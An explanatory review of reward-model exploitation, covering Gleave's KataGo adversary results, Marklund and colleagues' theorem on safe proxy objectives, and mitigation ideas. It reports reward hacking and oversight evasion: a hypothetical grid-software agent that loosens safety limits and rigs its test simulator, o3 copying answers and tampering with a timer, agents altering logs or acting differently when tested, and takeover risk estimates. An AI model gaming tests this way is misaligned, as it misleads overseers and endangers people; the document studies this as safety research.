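*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (Gleave, 2023) treats a reward model as one of several kinds of helper that developers use to train or check a main AI system. If the main system can exploit the helper, the method may fail even when the helper works well on ordinary cases. Gleave's subjective ratings depend on both the main system's ability and its incentive to exploit the helper.

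| Method | Ability | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| Debate and similar forms of AI-assisted oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation, extended by letting a model consult copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools that only audit the finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

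Imitation is safer because the main system is not rewarded for a high score, but it performs only about as well as the people it imitates. An auditing tool gives no training signal, but if developers change the training and try again whenever a system fails the audit, they still select to some extent for systems that pass.

Gleave uses evidence from the board game Go to show that greater ability does not remove such weaknesses. With colleagues, he trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player. The opponent used less than 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute and won 97 per cent of games against a superhuman version. It still won 76 per cent when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move, far more than the roughly 2,000 that are enough for strongly superhuman play.

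The comparison with reward models is imperfect because the researchers trained the opponent specifically to find weaknesses. But reinforcement learning has a similar effect on a policy, because it rewards the policy for exploiting any error that raises its score. In 2023 Gleave estimated a 20 per cent chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI transforms society, a 45 per cent chance that they would solve it only afterwards, and a 35 per cent chance that they never would.

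A reward model can be exploitable without causing a disaster. Gleave imagines one for a self-driving car that gives 1 point for reaching the destination, 3 for circling the block whenever certain stickers appear on road signs, and −10 for crashing. Optimising it could produce an annoying car, but not one that crashes on purpose. The developer needs a model that never scores a catastrophe highly, which may be easier than getting every score right.

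### How much information does a safe objective need?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a fixed objective may not achieve even this. They study objectives that score only the outcome, not the actions that led to it. In their model, a designer has a true reward between −1 and 1 for every outcome but can convey only limited information about these rewards. A proxy reward, which could be a neural network trained on human choices, has to be fixed before the agent learns what is possible in its environment. Once the agent has learned this, it picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

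Marklund and colleagues call an agent's performance catastrophic if its expected true reward falls below a safety threshold. They set this threshold somewhere between the performance of two robots. One has an untrained controller and will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The other is superintelligent and maximises a random reward, so it might rearrange the whole world to increase that reward.

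Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe proxy must contain:

bits ≥ (1/a) × [s log₂(s/b) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − b))]

Here s is the safety threshold, and b is the average true reward from optimising the best uninformed proxy, plus half its standard deviation. The attainability a is the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome.

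Suppose s = 0.5 and b = 0.001. The expression in square brackets is then about 4 bits, so the proxy needs at least 4 million bits if a is one in a million, and at least 4 billion if a is one in a billion. A preference label supplies at most one bit, so getting this information from labels alone would take at least that many labels. For comparison, Ban and colleagues trained their image scorer on about 5 million votes.

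The size of the outcome space matters because most outcomes are impossible in any given environment. If a designer described only one excellent outcome, the agent usually couldn't reach it and would pursue whichever reachable outcome the proxy ranked highest. In a simplified version of the proof, there are 1/a possible environments, each with its own set of reachable outcomes. The designer doesn't know which environment is real, so the proxy must identify a good outcome in most of them, and identifying each outcome requires additional information.

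The researchers give the example of a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a limit. The agent loosens those limits to prevent the shutdowns, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. Both changes raise the reward and make a severe blackout more likely. An agent that did nothing, or acted at random, would probably leave the grid as safe as before. The designer could forbid these two tricks after discovering them, but there may be far too many others to list in advance.

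The theorem depends on strong assumptions. It does not prove that optimising an arbitrary reward is disastrous, because the researchers assume that a large gap between the two kinds of ignorance is typical of the cases that concern them. It also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one gives no information about the others. Real reward models generalise, and their base models have already learned a great deal about human preferences from text, and that text would count towards the required bits.

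Marklund and colleagues partly address generalisation by grouping similar outcomes. A proxy that learns the reward of one outcome has the reward of its whole group, but learns nothing about other groups. The minimum has the same form, except that *a* is now the chance of reaching some outcome in a group. They argue that grouping may hardly help, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together.

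The result depends heavily on that last point. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each possible in one environment in a million. If they are all possible in the same environments, the factor 1/a remains a million. If each is possible independently of the others, the chance that at least one is possible is about 63 per cent, and the factor drops to 1.6. Grace's optimism amounts to a belief that learned values generalise across broad groups of outcomes. The theorem does not rule this out, but it shows how much a fixed proxy would have to generalise for unlimited optimisation to be safe.

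### Limits that would avoid the conclusion

The theorem concerns an agent that fully optimises a fixed proxy, so one way to avoid its result is to optimise less. Marklund and colleagues prove that a proxy with any positive amount of information can improve on uninformed behaviour if a strong enough KL penalty keeps the agent close to that behaviour. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The proof requires only that some uninformed policies turn out better than others. The improvement resembles the early rise in Gao's curves.

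Goldilocks' Law shows that a safe and useful amount of optimisation exists, but it doesn't show how to find that amount, and the improvement may be tiny. As a rough guide, a similar simplified model by Aouad and colleagues suggests that the KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons.

People could also keep updating the proxy while the agent works. The agent could ask them about uncertain outcomes, and they could correct what they see it do. The theorem's assumption of a fixed objective would then no longer hold, but this doesn't prove that the system is safe. Gleave warns that a policy may exploit a reward model faster than people can correct the model, or learn to deceive the people too. In Wolf's experiments, repeated relabelling reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it.

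Developers could also reward actions instead of outcomes, as imitation learning does. The agent then has no reason to search for unexpected ways to bring about a result, but developers give up much of what makes a superhuman system attractive. Most current systems stop learning before release, so they don't explicitly optimise a reward while in use. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such systems might still behave as if they were optimising one.

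Gleave prefers designs that can tolerate an exploited helper. Developers could deny the main system access to auditing tools and use several checks that work in different ways. They could also periodically revert the main system to an earlier version and retrain it with the latest reward model. The reward model would then only need to resist repeated use of the same exploit. Differences between the retrained system and the one it replaced might reveal an exploit.

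### From pictures to agents

Image generators exploit their scorers without planning to, which shows that exploiting a scorer takes no intelligence or intent. The same should be true for general agents trained with learned rewards. The finding that a larger scorer can still be a poor objective when used alone should also apply to them.

Agents, however, can exploit much more than a scorer's visual biases. Wang and colleagues distinguish four levels of reward hacking. At the lowest, a policy exaggerates surface features, as when an image generator produces oversaturated pictures. At the second, it takes shortcuts that look like real work, such as guessing an answer and inventing the reasoning. At the third, it manipulates the evaluator. At the highest, it changes the tests, logs or cameras used for oversight, which an ordinary image generator cannot access.

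*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* gives examples from language models that use tools. The testing organisation METR asked o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, to write a faster program. In one attempt, o3 copied the reference program's answer instead of computing it, and described this as a "cheating route" in a code comment. It later tampered with the timer that measured its speed. METR found that o3 attempted reward hacking in between 1 and 2 per cent of its tasks on two sets of tests.

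Because of this difference, developers can take only limited reassurance from successful repairs to image generators. Ban and colleagues examined faulty pictures, found common problems and wrote new rewards to counter them. The method works because the faults are visible and the generator does not behave differently when people inspect its work, whereas an agent might. In one of the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano said that AI systems can detect when they are being tested and already adjust to what they believe an evaluator wants (Gibbs, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, 2026).

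The consequences of an error also differ, because a user can delete a bad picture but the outcomes in Marklund's theory may be irreversible. The image experiments can show that optimisation finds a scorer's mistakes, but they give no estimate of how often a powerful agent's mistakes would be catastrophic.

Christiano, who led the 2017 research that taught a simulated robot to do backflips from human comparisons, is now much more worried than Grace was in 2022. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he opened the lectures by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", by which he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge and people can no longer stop them. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his estimate for the coming year. These estimates are one expert's judgement, and no experiment with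 reward models could produce them directly.

In an interview summarised by Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano said that better graders and fixes for reward hacks would help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and he hopes that AI systems will find a solution. Like Barnett's chain of models, each helping to align the next, this would require someone to be able to tell a solution that works from one that only looks convincing.
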